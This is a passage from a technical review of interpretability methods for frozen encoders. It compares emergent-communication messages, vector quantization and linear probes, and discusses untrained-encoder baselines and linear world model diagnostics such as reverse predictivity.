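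It took 40 to 50 rounds at about a third of the way through the network, and up to 80 near the output. When Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction of motion by editing along one probe's axis, the decoded direction ended up more than 80 degrees from the target. Changing all the components together brought the error below half a degree. Editing the direction therefore requires changing every copy of the information, even though one probe is enough to read it.

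The same problem applies to messages, though. Zeroing a symbol changes what the receiver gets but not the encoder, so the fair comparison is with zeroing a probe's output, which is just as easy. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) built this kind of interface on purpose in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They compute a score for each of a set of named concepts from a trained network's representation, and a simple predictor works from those scores. In their user study, people improved the model's performance by editing it concept by concept, without retraining it or using data from the new setting.

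One weakness of probe outputs as an interface is that they are real numbers, so an elasticity score could carry traces of friction or lighting in its decimal places. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes a check for this in models that classify birds using concepts. The check involves training one linear probe on the concept scores and another on rounded scores, then measuring how much accuracy the rounding removes. For the ramp, one could round each of the two probe outputs to five levels. Together they would then have the same 4.64 bits as a two-symbol message, so probes and messages could be compared at equal capacity.

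Such a bank would still differ from a message because the researcher assigns elasticity to the first output and friction to the second. In the game, the sender gets no labels specifying which position to use for each property, or that it should separate the properties at all. With two symbols per video, only 43 of 80 senders on the ramp separated them.

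## How much of the message structure comes from the encoder

Those 80 senders received the same DINOv2 features and training, and differed only in their random starting weights. Kaszyński calls a code compositional if its PosDis is above 0.4. In the 37 runs that did not meet this threshold, PosDis averaged 0.244, and both symbols carried a mixture of elasticity and friction. The same features led to two different kinds of code, so the separation in a message is not simply copied from the features. The features may still make such a code easier or harder to learn.

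### The same features under different training

Kaszyński's control experiments on the ramp keep the DINOv2 features and change the training. Accuracy in the table is for held-out combinations.

| Training | Symbols per video | PosDis | Compositional runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LazImpa | 2 | 0.165 | 0% | 70.3% |
| One sender, no receiver resets | 2 | 0.311 | 20% | 77.7% |
| One sender, receiver resets | 2 | 0.444 | 54% | 76.7% |
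| One sender, receiver resets | 4 | 0.345 | 35% | 87.1% |
| Three senders, receiver resets | 6 | 0.998 | 100% | 98.1% |
| Four senders, receiver resets | 8 | 0.999 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Four senders, random frames | 8 | 0.998 | 100% | 97.3% |

LazImpa is an earlier method for making emergent codes efficient. It penalizes the sender for using a varied vocabulary and makes the receiver answer before it has the whole message. If the first symbol encoded only elasticity, the receiver would have to guess friction at that point, so the method rewards symbols that encode both, which probably explains its low PosDis.

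Resetting the receivers raised PosDis from 0.311 to 0.444 (another table in the paper gives 0.486). It did not raise accuracy, which was 77.7 per cent without resets and 76.7 per cent across all the runs with them. Kaszyński instead compares the 77.7 per cent to 79.3 per cent, which is the average of only the 43 compositional runs with resets.

Message structure increases most when each video has several senders. The paper calls the version with one sender per video "two agents", counting one sender for each ball. Kaszyński argues that senders who each see part of a video and compress it independently are pushed towards symbols that stand for one property. Giving the four senders random frames instead of consecutive ones changed almost nothing, so he ruled out the simpler explanation that one sender sees the slide and another the bounce.

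His control for channel capacity is weaker. He describes the single sender with four symbols as matched in bandwidth to the four-sender system, but the four senders send two symbols each, eight in total. The control can transmit 9.3 bits per video and the four senders 18.6. A matched control would be one sender with eight symbols. Still, doubling a single sender's symbols from two to four showed no sign of raising PosDis, so he may well be right that the number of senders matters more than capacity.

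Using discrete symbols seems to matter less than one might expect. In the collision game, Kaszyński replaced each symbol with five real numbers, kept everything else the same, and got comparable accuracy. He then zeroed one block of the message at a time and scored how far the damage was confined to one property. The score was 0.807 with symbols and 0.722 with real numbers. Training was less stable with real numbers, and 5 of the 20 runs collapsed.

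### What the labels contribute

The correct comparisons shape the sender even before the game starts, although Kaszyński writes that the senders "received no property labels and no supervision on message structure". He trains the oracle on these comparisons for 100 passes, then copies the layers that summarize the video into the sender, so the sender starts with layers already tuned to elasticity and friction. During the game, the receiver has a separate output for each property, and the training objective adds the errors on the two.

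That supervision matters because the balls alone do not determine which properties count as the factors. The scrambled code from the toy example has a PosDis of 0 when measured against elasticity and friction. But we could equally well describe each ball by the code's two symbols, the remainders (*e* + *f*) mod 5 and (*e* + 2*f*) mod 5, and measured against these the same code scores 1. All 25 pairs of remainders are equally likely, as are all 25 pairs of elasticity and friction. Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues (2021) generalise this result in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*. Reshuffling equally likely combinations leaves them equally likely, so their frequencies cannot distinguish one set of factors from another. A learner that arrives at the "right" factors therefore needs a bias from another source, such as the form of the inputs, the network or the training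 objective.

In experiments by Kuciński and colleagues, a sender saw images of objects in four shapes and four colours and sent two symbols to a receiver, which had one output for colour and one for shape. The researchers then randomly permuted the 16 combinations and trained the two outputs on the resulting artificial labels, each of which covered a mix of colours and shapes. The messages became compositional with respect to the artificial labels rather than colour and shape. Of all the biases the researchers studied, the receiver's two outputs had the strongest effect in making messages compositional.

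Their sender learned from pixels, so it could develop whatever features the labels required. A small sender trained on frozen features has less freedom to do so. The same test could be applied there by permuting the 25 combinations of elasticity and friction and asking the comparison questions about the artificial labels, with the encoder unchanged. If the messages separated the artificial factors as cleanly as the physical ones, the structure would come mainly from the questions. If the senders failed, or succeeded only with symbols that mixed the artificial factors, the features would have to favour the physical factors.

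However, giving the sender one symbol per property is not enough to make each symbol encode a different property. When Kaszyński added damping as a third property to the ramp and gave the sender three symbols, all three carried more information about damping than about either of the other properties. Damping was also the easiest property for the oracle, which judged it correctly 98.6 per cent of the time, compared with 85 to 87 per cent for elasticity and friction.

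### Separation without a pretrained encoder

The most specialized senders in Kaszyński's comparison across domains worked without a pretrained encoder. He simulated a mass on a spring, with five levels of stiffness and five of damping, and recorded its position and velocity at four moments. A frozen network with random weights turned each pair of numbers into 384 features, and each of four senders received the features for one moment. They answered both questions correctly 93.8 per cent of the time. Their specialization, a score for how far each sender concentrates on one property, was 0.946, compared with 0.688 on the ramp with DINOv2 features.

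The physics explains much of this. The position of the mass follows

$$x(t) = A\,e^{-\gamma t}\cos(\omega t)$$

where γ is proportional to the damping and ω depends mostly on the stiffness. Differentiating gives the velocity, and at *t* = 0 it equals −γ times the position, whatever the stiffness. The first sender's input therefore reveals the damping and contains nothing about the stiffness, so that sender could hardly fail to specialize. It still did when Kaszyński replaced the random network with plain copies of the two input numbers. Its symbols had a mutual information of 1.23 with damping and 0.005 with stiffness. Two of the other senders lost most of their specialization, and the average fell to 0.52. A fixed random transformation, with no training behind it, had made the messages tidier.

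Position and velocity are already physical quantities, whereas a video encoder has to extract them from pixels. The spring result therefore does not show how senders would do with an untrained V-JEPA 2, and Kaszyński did not try one. That baseline would separate two contributions of pretraining that his results do not distinguish. If messages based on the untrained encoder had near-chance accuracy, pretraining would have supplied the physical information, but the senders could still be responsible for how the messages arrange it. If accuracy stayed the same but PosDis fell, pretraining would have made the factors easier to separate. If neither fell, the messages would not be evidence of anything V-JEPA 2 had learned. Both scores are needed because messages that carry almost no information can still have a high PosDis.

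The outcome is hard to guess. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a wide enough random feature map also allows a linear readout. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido and colleagues) uses a measure of surprise to compare five trained versions of the earlier V-JEPA with 20 untrained copies. On one benchmark, training raised accuracy for object permanence from 51.4 to 85.7 per cent. For whether an object has enough support to stay up, accuracy rose from 58.4 per cent, already somewhat above the nominal chance level of 50, to 98.1. There was no significant gain for collisions. Yet collisions are where Kaszyński locates the benefit of training on video, although surprise is a different measure from message accuracy and V-JEPA 2 is a newer model.

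### Where the encoder makes a difference

Messages carry more information about properties that are easier to read from the encoder's features. Kaszyński trained senders to compare photographs on six visual properties, including brightness, saturation and edge density. The amount of information the messages carried about each property correlated at 0.964 with how well the oracle could read that property from the features. The correlation was still 0.953 when training gave more weight to the difficult properties. It is based on only six properties, but it fits the result from the ramp, where damping displaced the other two properties in the messages.

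There is also some evidence that the encoder affects how the content is arranged. For the collision scenes, Kaszyński compared a small DINOv2 with a version that has about 14 times as many parameters, keeping the questions, receivers, resets and number of symbols the same. The oracle scored 78.7 per cent on the small model's features and 77.3 per cent on the large one's. With four senders, the messages scored 77.7 and 74.6 per cent. But PosDis was 0.904 for the small model, with all 20 runs compositional, and 0.530 for the large one, with 13 of 20 compositional.

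Output size alone does not seem to explain the large model's result. The model outputs 1,024 numbers per frame instead of 384, which gives the senders more weights to train, but V-JEPA 2 also outputs 1,024, and its messages reached 0.962. Some property of the features that the oracle's accuracy does not measure seems to affect how readily senders separate the factors. This is the best reason to think that messages can reveal structure in an encoder that an accuracy score misses, though it does not identify that structure. One could look for it directly by training a probe for each factor and measuring how much the two probes' directions overlap.

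The features of V-JEPA 2 seem less neatly separated than its messages. Joseph and colleagues found that the direction of motion and the difference between possible and impossible events become readable at about the same depth in the network, but lie in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. One would expect a physics engine to use a single velocity variable for both. They conclude that the model represents motion in a distributed, task-specific way. Speed was readable well before direction, so the encoder does separate some quantities, and they did not test mass ratio or restitution. Still, their results make it likely that the trained senders did much of the separating.

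Kaszyński also tried letting the encoder learn during the game. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the ramp raised the R² of a linear probe for elasticity from 0.953 to 0.988, but message accuracy fell from 78.0 to 67.8 per cent and the number of compositional runs fell from 12 to 8 out of 20. He concludes that freezing the encoder forces the structure to develop in the channel, but overfitting would explain the fall just as well. DINOv2 has 22 million parameters, and the training set has only 240 videos of 20 combinations. An encoder that learned to recognize those combinations would resemble encoder B in the toy example, and a probe tested on familiar combinations could still recover elasticity from it. The probe score also covers only elasticity, while the messages had to convey friction too. The experiment shows that probe scores and message accuracy can move in opposite directions, but it does not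 establish the cause.

The run with a PosDis of 0.993 and 33.7 per cent accuracy was one of these fine-tuned runs. If the accuracy is a joint score, a message that conveyed one property perfectly and nothing about the other would score about 50 per cent, so this run's messages conveyed neither property reliably on held-out combinations.

Messages can also fail when the features are good. In another game, a sender saw a photograph and the receiver had to pick its category from five candidates. Kaszyński trained the agents on 80 categories and tested them on 20 new ones. The receiver was right 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Choosing the nearest neighbour in the same DINOv2 features was right 50.2 per cent of the time. The senders had memorized codes for the training categories. On the same images and features, messages for comparing brightness and saturation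 scored 75.9 per cent, about the same as the oracle. Anyone who had run only the category game might have concluded that DINOv2 features contain little information about unfamiliar objects.

### Symbols without a receiver

One way to avoid the receiver's influence is to do without a receiver. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu Hung Ming turned V-JEPA 2 features into symbols by *vector quantization*. The method keeps a *codebook*, a short list of vectors of the same kind as the features, and replaces each feature vector with the number of the nearest entry:

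$$s = \arg\min_k \lVert z - c_k \rVert$$

Here *z* is the feature vector and *c*ₖ is the *k*-th codebook entry. During training, each entry moves towards the average of the vectors assigned to it. The procedure is close to ordinary clustering and uses no labels.

Liu argues that a probe or language model attached to an encoder has learned parameters of its own, which may be partly responsible for a good result. The quantizer has no labels to learn from, and the frozen encoder cannot adapt to it. Liu therefore concludes that any structure in the symbols is "attributable entirely to V-JEPA 2's pre-trained representations".

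The training set contained 48 short videos of five activities. V-JEPA 2 divides each video into 1,568 patches, and a trained linear projection followed by an eight-entry codebook assigned each patch a symbol. The most common symbol among the patches represented the whole video. Liu compared archery with bowling (for grip), kite flying with high jumping (for the shape of the object) and marching with archery (for the timing of the motion). The mutual information between symbol and activity was 0.036, 0.036 and 0.117 bits, or 1.2 to 3.9 per cent of the three bits that eight symbols can carry. The differences were statistically significant, with *p* of about 0.0001 for the first two pairs and lower for the last.

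These numbers rest on very few videos. According to the reported shares, symbol 5 stood for all the archery videos and nine tenths of the bowling videos, and the remaining tenth of the bowling videos got symbol 4. With ten videos per activity, that is one video. The mutual information for such a split is 0.052 bits, or 0.036 in units based on the natural logarithm, so the published figures appear to be in the wrong unit. The same calculation for marching, with seven, two and one videos on three symbols, gives 0.169 bits, or 0.117 in natural units. (The maximum is not three bits either, because a choice between two equally frequent activities contains only one.)

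Counting each of the 20 videos 16 times also reproduces the published *p*-value for bowling exactly. Liu warns that the tests treat parts of a video as independent observations, and that the effective sample is about nine or ten videos per activity. He leaves a permutation test, which shuffles the activity labels, for later work. That test is easy to do by hand with one symbol per video. A single odd video is always in one activity or the other, so every shuffle produces a difference as large as the one between archery and bowling. The three odd marching videos are in the same activity in 21 per cent of shuffles. At the level of whole videos, none of the three comparisons is evidence of a difference.

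Liu's own baseline feeds random Gaussian noise through the same pipeline. The noise gave mutual information below 10⁻⁷, and the results for real videos were 3.6 million to 11.7 million times larger. The formula for this ratio adds 10⁻⁸ to the denominator to prevent division by zero, and 0.036 divided by 10⁻⁸ is 3.6 million. The baseline was therefore practically zero, and the added constant determined the size of the ratio. The mutual information would be zero if, for example, all the noise inputs got the same symbol.

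The claim is about what V-JEPA 2 learned in pretraining, so its features need to be compared with those of an untrained V-JEPA 2, quantized on the same videos, rather than with noise. A quantizer without labels cannot invent a link between symbols and activities, so any such link must have come through the features. But the features may simply have passed it on from the video. Archery ranges are outdoors and bowling lanes are indoors, and even an encoder with random weights would preserve some of that difference in colour and texture.

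The two baselines can disagree in language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to rebuild a network's internal vectors from a few entries in a large dictionary. They had another language model explain when each entry is active, and scored each explanation on how well it predicted this activity. Replacing the input with Gaussian noise brought the score close to chance, but randomizing the network's weights and giving it real text often left the score about as high as for the trained network, especially in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already present in the text. However, with random weights, entries tended to respond to one or a few words or word fragments at every depth, while in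 the trained network they became less tied to single words in later layers.

Liu's quantizer can also create clusters, because a codebook would cut even smoothly varying features into separate regions. He acknowledges that some of the symbolic structure may come from this. The trained projection is another problem. Vector quantization usually includes a decoder that must rebuild the input, which keeps the symbols informative. Here the only stated training loss for the projection is the distance between its output and the nearest codebook entry, which it can reduce by mapping different features to almost the same point. The loss fell from 0.0086 to below 0.0001 within 200 steps.

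The most common symbol was the same for all five activities. Liu interprets this as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions in a compact shared region because they obey the same physics. A projection trained to pull vectors together would produce the same pattern. The result was also sensitive to the quantizer's settings. With the same encoder, two of three combinations of learning settings made the codebook collapse, and in an earlier version that averaged the patches at each time step, the difference between archery and bowling was not significant (*p* = 0.357).

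## Linear probes that succeed on untrained encoders

Since at least 2018, researchers who probe language models have compared trained encoders with untrained copies, and they have often found that probes on the untrained copies score only slightly lower. This is partly because the probe itself learns from its labels.

### Arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the probe's own contribution by training it on meaningless labels. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or adjective. For the *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be labeled a preposition in every sentence. No encoder can have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word.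 *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The table shows their results for the first of two context-dependent layers in ELMo, a language model from 2018. "Rank 10" means the linear probe has to pass everything through ten intermediate numbers.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
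| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes' accuracies are within 0.3 points on real tags but range from 64 to 93 per cent on random tags. The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, though it could memorize random tags for most of the vocabulary. The usual remedy was dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, but it left the large probe's selectivity at 4.1. Even the linear probe memorized a good deal, learning 71 per cent of the random tags. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

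Researchers still use control tasks, adapting the random labels to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing the position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

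However, selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. The random tag depends only on the word, so the control task gets easier when the representation makes the word easy to identify. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6 per cent on real tags with ELMo's second layer, slightly lower than with the first, but its accuracy on random tags fell to 65.2 per cent and its selectivity rose to 31.4. They suggest that the first layer's small lead may come from easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a more serious case, in which a probe based on prompting a language model reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion.

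### Untrained language encoders

*What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) reported that a sentence encoder with random weights did very well on probing tasks. Its inputs were trained word vectors, and multiplying them by a random matrix at each step leaves a trace of each word's position. In the literature, "untrained" often means that only the layers above the word vectors are random.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found out where such scores come from by varying the number of labels used to train the probe. They used a nonlinear probe on a randomly initialized LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word. With all the labels, the untrained LSTM scored only 3 points below their best trained encoder on parts of speech, and 8 points below it on a finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags. With 1 per cent of the labels,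 it scored below every trained encoder and below the simple rule of giving each word its most frequent tag.

They suspected that the probe was identifying neighbouring words and memorizing which tags went with which combinations. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single vector, and the probes did better on the untrained encoder than on any of the trained ones. The input could largely be recovered from the untrained encoder's vectors, so a probe with enough labels could memorize the tags for each combination of words.

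Hewitt and Liang's results fit this explanation. A linear probe on an untrained network scored 96.3 per cent on real tags, almost the same as a probe on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6, compared with 31.4 for the ELMo probe. Training mattered more for a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, where a probe scored 79.9 per cent on the untrained network and 89.7 per cent on ELMo's first layer.

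*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses a measure that includes the probe's effort as well as its accuracy. In one version, Alice must transmit the labels to Bob, who has only the representations. She sends a small batch in full, both train the same probe on it, and she uses the probe's predictions to shorten the next, larger batch. The total number of bits is small only if the probe predicts well after few examples. On ELMo's lowest layer, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, 96.3 per cent against 93.7, but the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones 173. Description length also separates trained from untrained encoders more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment, accuracy on parts of speech was 97.8 per cent with a trained encoder and 95.7 with an untrained one, while the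 code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Description length would also distinguish encoders A and B in the toy example, because a probe on encoder B cannot predict a combination until it has been trained on it.

### Why random features can be enough

Untrained encoders do well for reasons beyond memorized words. A general mathematical argument goes back to Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. A kernel machine makes predictions from a function κ(*x*, *x*′) that measures how similar two inputs are, and training one on a large dataset is slow. Rahimi and Recht replaced the similarity function with a list of random functions of each input, chosen so that the dot product of two inputs' lists approximates κ. A fast linear method applied to these lists can then replace the kernel machine.

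Kutluozen and colleagues apply this to probes. Let ψ*_ω*(*x*) be a feature with random parameters ω, for example a cosine wave with a random frequency and phase. If a property *z* is smooth enough for the kernel, one can write it exactly as a weighted average over all possible features:

$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\right]$$

An untrained encoder with *d* outputs contains a random sample of *d* such features. Averaging over the sample gives

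$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$$

This is a linear readout, because each β(ω*ᵢ*) is a fixed number that multiplies one output. It differs from *z* only by sampling error. For an untrained encoder, the expected squared error is at most *K*²*R*²/*d*, where *K* is the largest value a feature can take and *R* measures how complicated the property is for this kernel. Doubling the width of the encoder halves the bound.

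A random layer can make even encoder C from the toy example, which a linear probe cannot read, fully readable by one. If we feed the encoder's two outputs into 25 random cosine waves, the 25 combinations become vectors that are linearly independent with probability 1, so a linear probe can reproduce any labelling of them, including the true elasticities.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but a probe may not find them from a limited number of labels. Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder did badly when labels were scarce. The required width may also be enormous for a complicated property, such as the position of a small object in a detailed image. Encoders usually output between a few hundred and a few thousand numbers, and Kutluozen and colleagues treat it as an open empirical question whether that is enough for the argument to apply.

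### Linear world models and kernel machines

A linear probe can succeed perfectly on two very different kinds of representation. In what Kutluozen and colleagues call a *linear world model*, the factors account for most of the variation in the representation. In a *kernel machine*, the factors are one linear readout among many, and most of the variation is not linearly related to them. If the possible values of two factors are pictured as a square sheet, the sheet lies flat in the representation space of a linear world model, but in a kernel machine it may bend through many other dimensions that the probe does not measure.

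For a representation *h*(*x*), the formal definition is

$$h(x) = W\tilde z(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varepsilon(x)\rVert^2 \le \sigma^2 \lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

Here *z̃* contains the factors, transformed to be uncorrelated with variance 1, μ is a constant, and ε is a remainder uncorrelated with the factors. The squared norm of *W* equals the variance due to the factors, so σ² is an upper bound on the ratio of the remainder's variance to the variance due to the factors. Encoder A has a σ² of 0.

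Their first diagnostic, *reverse predictivity*, turns the probe around and predicts the whole representation from the factors:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\min_{V,\mu}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - Vz(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - \mathbb{E}h\rVert^2}$$

Suppose a representation has 100 entries with equal variance, of which two are factors and 98 are unrelated to them. An ordinary "forward" probe recovers the factors perfectly, but the reverse R² is only 0.02. Reverse R² also separates encoders A and B, which an ordinary probe could not distinguish. It is 1 for encoder A and 1/12 for encoder B, which has 25 one-hot outputs.

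A linear function of *r* factors can vary in at most *r* independent directions. The reverse R² therefore cannot exceed the share of variance in the representation's *r* leading *principal components*, the perpendicular directions along which it varies most. With λ*ᵢ* as the variance along the *i*-th of these, the ceiling is

$$C_r = \frac{\sum_{i \le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Dividing the reverse R² by this ceiling makes encoders with different spreads of variance easier to compare. But the ratio is not safe to use alone. Encoder B spreads its variance evenly over 24 directions, so its ceiling for two factors is 1/12. Its reverse R² is also 1/12, which makes its ratio 1, the same as encoder A's. Kutluozen and colleagues report both numbers.

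*Spectral concentration*, the second diagnostic, measures whether the factors line up with the leading directions, regardless of how much variance each direction carries. One keeps the top *r* principal components, rescales each to a variance of 1, and computes the reverse R² again. This gives the share of a component's variance that a linear function of the factors explains, averaged over the *r* components. It is close to 1 for a linear world model and low for an encoder whose leading directions mostly reflect something other than the factors.

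The last diagnostic is transfer, which involves training a probe on images in one visual style and testing it on images in another style with the same underlying factors. The probe should still work if the encoder represents position the same way in both styles, but should fail if the probe relied on features specific to the first. A linear world model scores high on all three diagnostics, but a high score does not prove that an encoder is one.

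### A simulation with known factors

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the diagnostics on two factors whose values were drawn at random from a square. They used a fixed set of 256 random cosine waves to turn each pair of values into an input, which a small nonlinear network then turned into a representation. They left some networks with their random weights and trained others to output the two factors, with or without *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights.

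A linear probe recovered the factors almost perfectly from untrained networks that were about 100 or more units wide. At a width of 1,024, forward R² was 1.000 for the untrained network and for both kinds of trained network. Reverse R² was 0.9935 for the network trained with weight decay, 0.7841 for the one trained without it, and about 0.2 for the untrained network.

The two trained networks probably differ because weight decay penalises the large weights needed to read weak signals. If a factor lies along a direction in which the representation hardly varies, the readout needs a large weight to amplify it. Weight decay therefore favours representations in which the factors take up the leading directions. In the network trained with weight decay, the two leading directions carried 99.57 per cent of the variance, compared with about 25 per cent in the untrained network.

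The other diagnostics were less decisive at this width. Spectral concentration for the untrained network was 0.71, up from 0.31 at a width of 64. Instead of changing the style, the simulation trained probes on points near the centre of the square and tested them farther out. R² was 0.892 for the untrained network and at least 0.996 for the trained ones. So a wide random network can score fairly well on two of the three tests, at least when there are only two factors and the networks see no irrelevant variation.

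### Pretrained vision models

Real images have far more sources of variation. For their main experiment, Kutluozen and colleagues generated scenes with four people and two animals, each placed somewhere in its own part of the picture. They drew 10,000 layouts in two styles, an underwater world and a Western one, and probed for the objects' twelve position coordinates. Their main encoder was DINOv3, which represents an image as 768 numbers. It is a successor to the DINOv2 model in Kaszyński's experiments.

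In the first comparison, the probe's forward R² was 0.88 for pretrained DINOv3 and 0.33 for an untrained copy. But the probe was a ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and the untrained features had 14 to 29 times less variance than the pretrained ones. The probe needed larger weights to read the untrained features, so the same penalty lowered its score on them much more. When the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each encoder, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66, so the penalty had caused more than half of the original gap.

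The table gives the tuned results, averaged over the two styles, and a control on the raw pixels of the images shrunk to 32 by 32.

| Measure | Pretrained DINOv3 | Untrained DINOv3 | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Reverse R² as share of ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 | – |
| Correlation in the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 | – |

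The pretrained model does much better than its untrained copy on every measure but is still far from a linear world model on all the diagnostics, so Kutluozen and colleagues place it in the middle of the scale. Pretraining also concentrated the position information in fewer directions. In the underwater style, 17 principal components held 90 per cent of the variance that the positions could predict, compared with 55 to 59 in untrained copies.

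The pixel column weakens the case that pretraining created this structure. A linear probe reads the positions almost perfectly from the pixels, probably because each object has its own area and a fixed background, so which pixels change depends on where the object is. The shrunken images still have 3,072 values, four times as many as DINOv3's output. Reverse R² is also nearly as high for the pixels as for DINOv3, and higher as a share of the ceiling. The untrained copy may score low partly because its random layers mix up the picture, in which case a higher score than the copy's is a modest achievement.

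Transfer across styles is better evidence that training did something useful. On features averaged over image patches, and with the fixed penalty, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained copy it fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the pretrained model's lead stayed at about 0.4. Kutluozen and colleagues consider this their strongest result. They report correlations because the two styles produce features on different scales. After they corrected the scale, DINOv3's image summary gave R² values of 0.16 and 0.31 in the two directions of transfer, against 0.02 or less without training. The feature directions that encode position therefore carry over to the new style, but they explain only a modest share of the variation in position there.

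The pattern also doesn't hold for every encoder. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had a correlation across styles of 0.34 with pretraining and 0.31 without. For ResNet-50, an older image classifier, the untrained network scored higher than the pretrained one on transfer (0.46 against 0.27) and slightly higher on forward R² (0.95 against 0.93).

Better decoding did not bring the encoder closer to a linear world model either. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A larger general-purpose encoder represents many other things, so the twelve positions account for a smaller share of its representation. Results were similar on photographs of faces labelled with 40 attributes that such models might encode. Pretrained DINOv3 and CLIP reached 0.28 to 0.36 of their ceilings, while untrained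 copies reached 0.07 to 0.11.

On simpler images, the untrained encoder can look like the better world model. In 3D Shapes, a collection of rendered images of single objects, a probe had a forward R² of 0.96 with both the pretrained and untrained versions of DINOv3, but reverse R² was 0.11 for the pretrained version and 0.67 for the untrained one. Raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84, because colour and size account for much of the pixel variation. An encoder whose output stays close to its input can therefore have a high reverse R² without having learned anything.

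This comparison also depended on how the researchers coded the factors. They had coded hue as a position on a circle. When they instead numbered every factor's values in order, the pretrained version of DINOv3 moved ahead by 0.075. Reverse R² thus scores an encoder together with a particular list and coding of factors, and it makes little sense as a general measure of encoder quality.

### Faithful representations that score badly

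The diagnostics are linear, so, as Kutluozen and colleagues point out, a factor stored faithfully on a curved surface also scores low. Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers, the cosine and sine of the angle of a ball's motion, and all angles are equally likely. The encoder represents the ball's direction perfectly and nothing else. But if we describe the direction by its angle from −180 to 180 degrees, forward R² is 0.61 and reverse R² is only 0.30, because a straight line fits a circle poorly. If we describe it by the cosine and sine, both scores are 1. A low score therefore rules out a linear world model of the factors as the researcher wrote them down, but the representation may still be ordered in other ways.

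A linear probe can also fail on an encoder that does store its concepts linearly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines *superposition*, where a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept adds its own fixed direction to the representation, but the directions overlap and interfere. Recovering the concepts then requires a nonlinear method that relies on only a few being active at a time. Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration would also underrate such concepts, since each accounts for little of the variance.

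### Subtracting the untrained score

Even a simple probe is more informative if its score on an untrained encoder is subtracted. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) includes this subtraction in its score. The paper studies whether language models learn who did what to whom just from predicting the next word. Given the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the probe should mark "the dog". It scores every position as a possible start or end of the answer, and F1 measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones.

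They trained four small language models on Wikipedia text and compared the probe on each frozen model with two references, the same probe on a model with random weights and a version in which the whole model learned the task. Their score is

$$E = \frac{F1_{\text{frozen}} - F1_{\text{random}}}{F1_{\text{full}} - F1_{\text{random}}}$$

For the largest model, with 57 million parameters excluding word vectors, the three F1 scores were 44.7 when frozen, 26.1 when random and 65.8 when fully trained. *E* is therefore 18.6 divided by 39.7, or 0.47. Without any pretraining, the random model reached more than half of the frozen model's score. Kaszyński did not test an untrained copy of V-JEPA 2, so *E* cannot be calculated for his probe.

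The ratio can mislead in comparisons between models. The contribution of pretraining rose with model size, from 12.1 to 18.6 points, but the benefit of full training rose faster, so the ratio fell from 0.60 in the smallest model, which had 0.4 million parameters. The difference between the frozen and random scores is easier to interpret.

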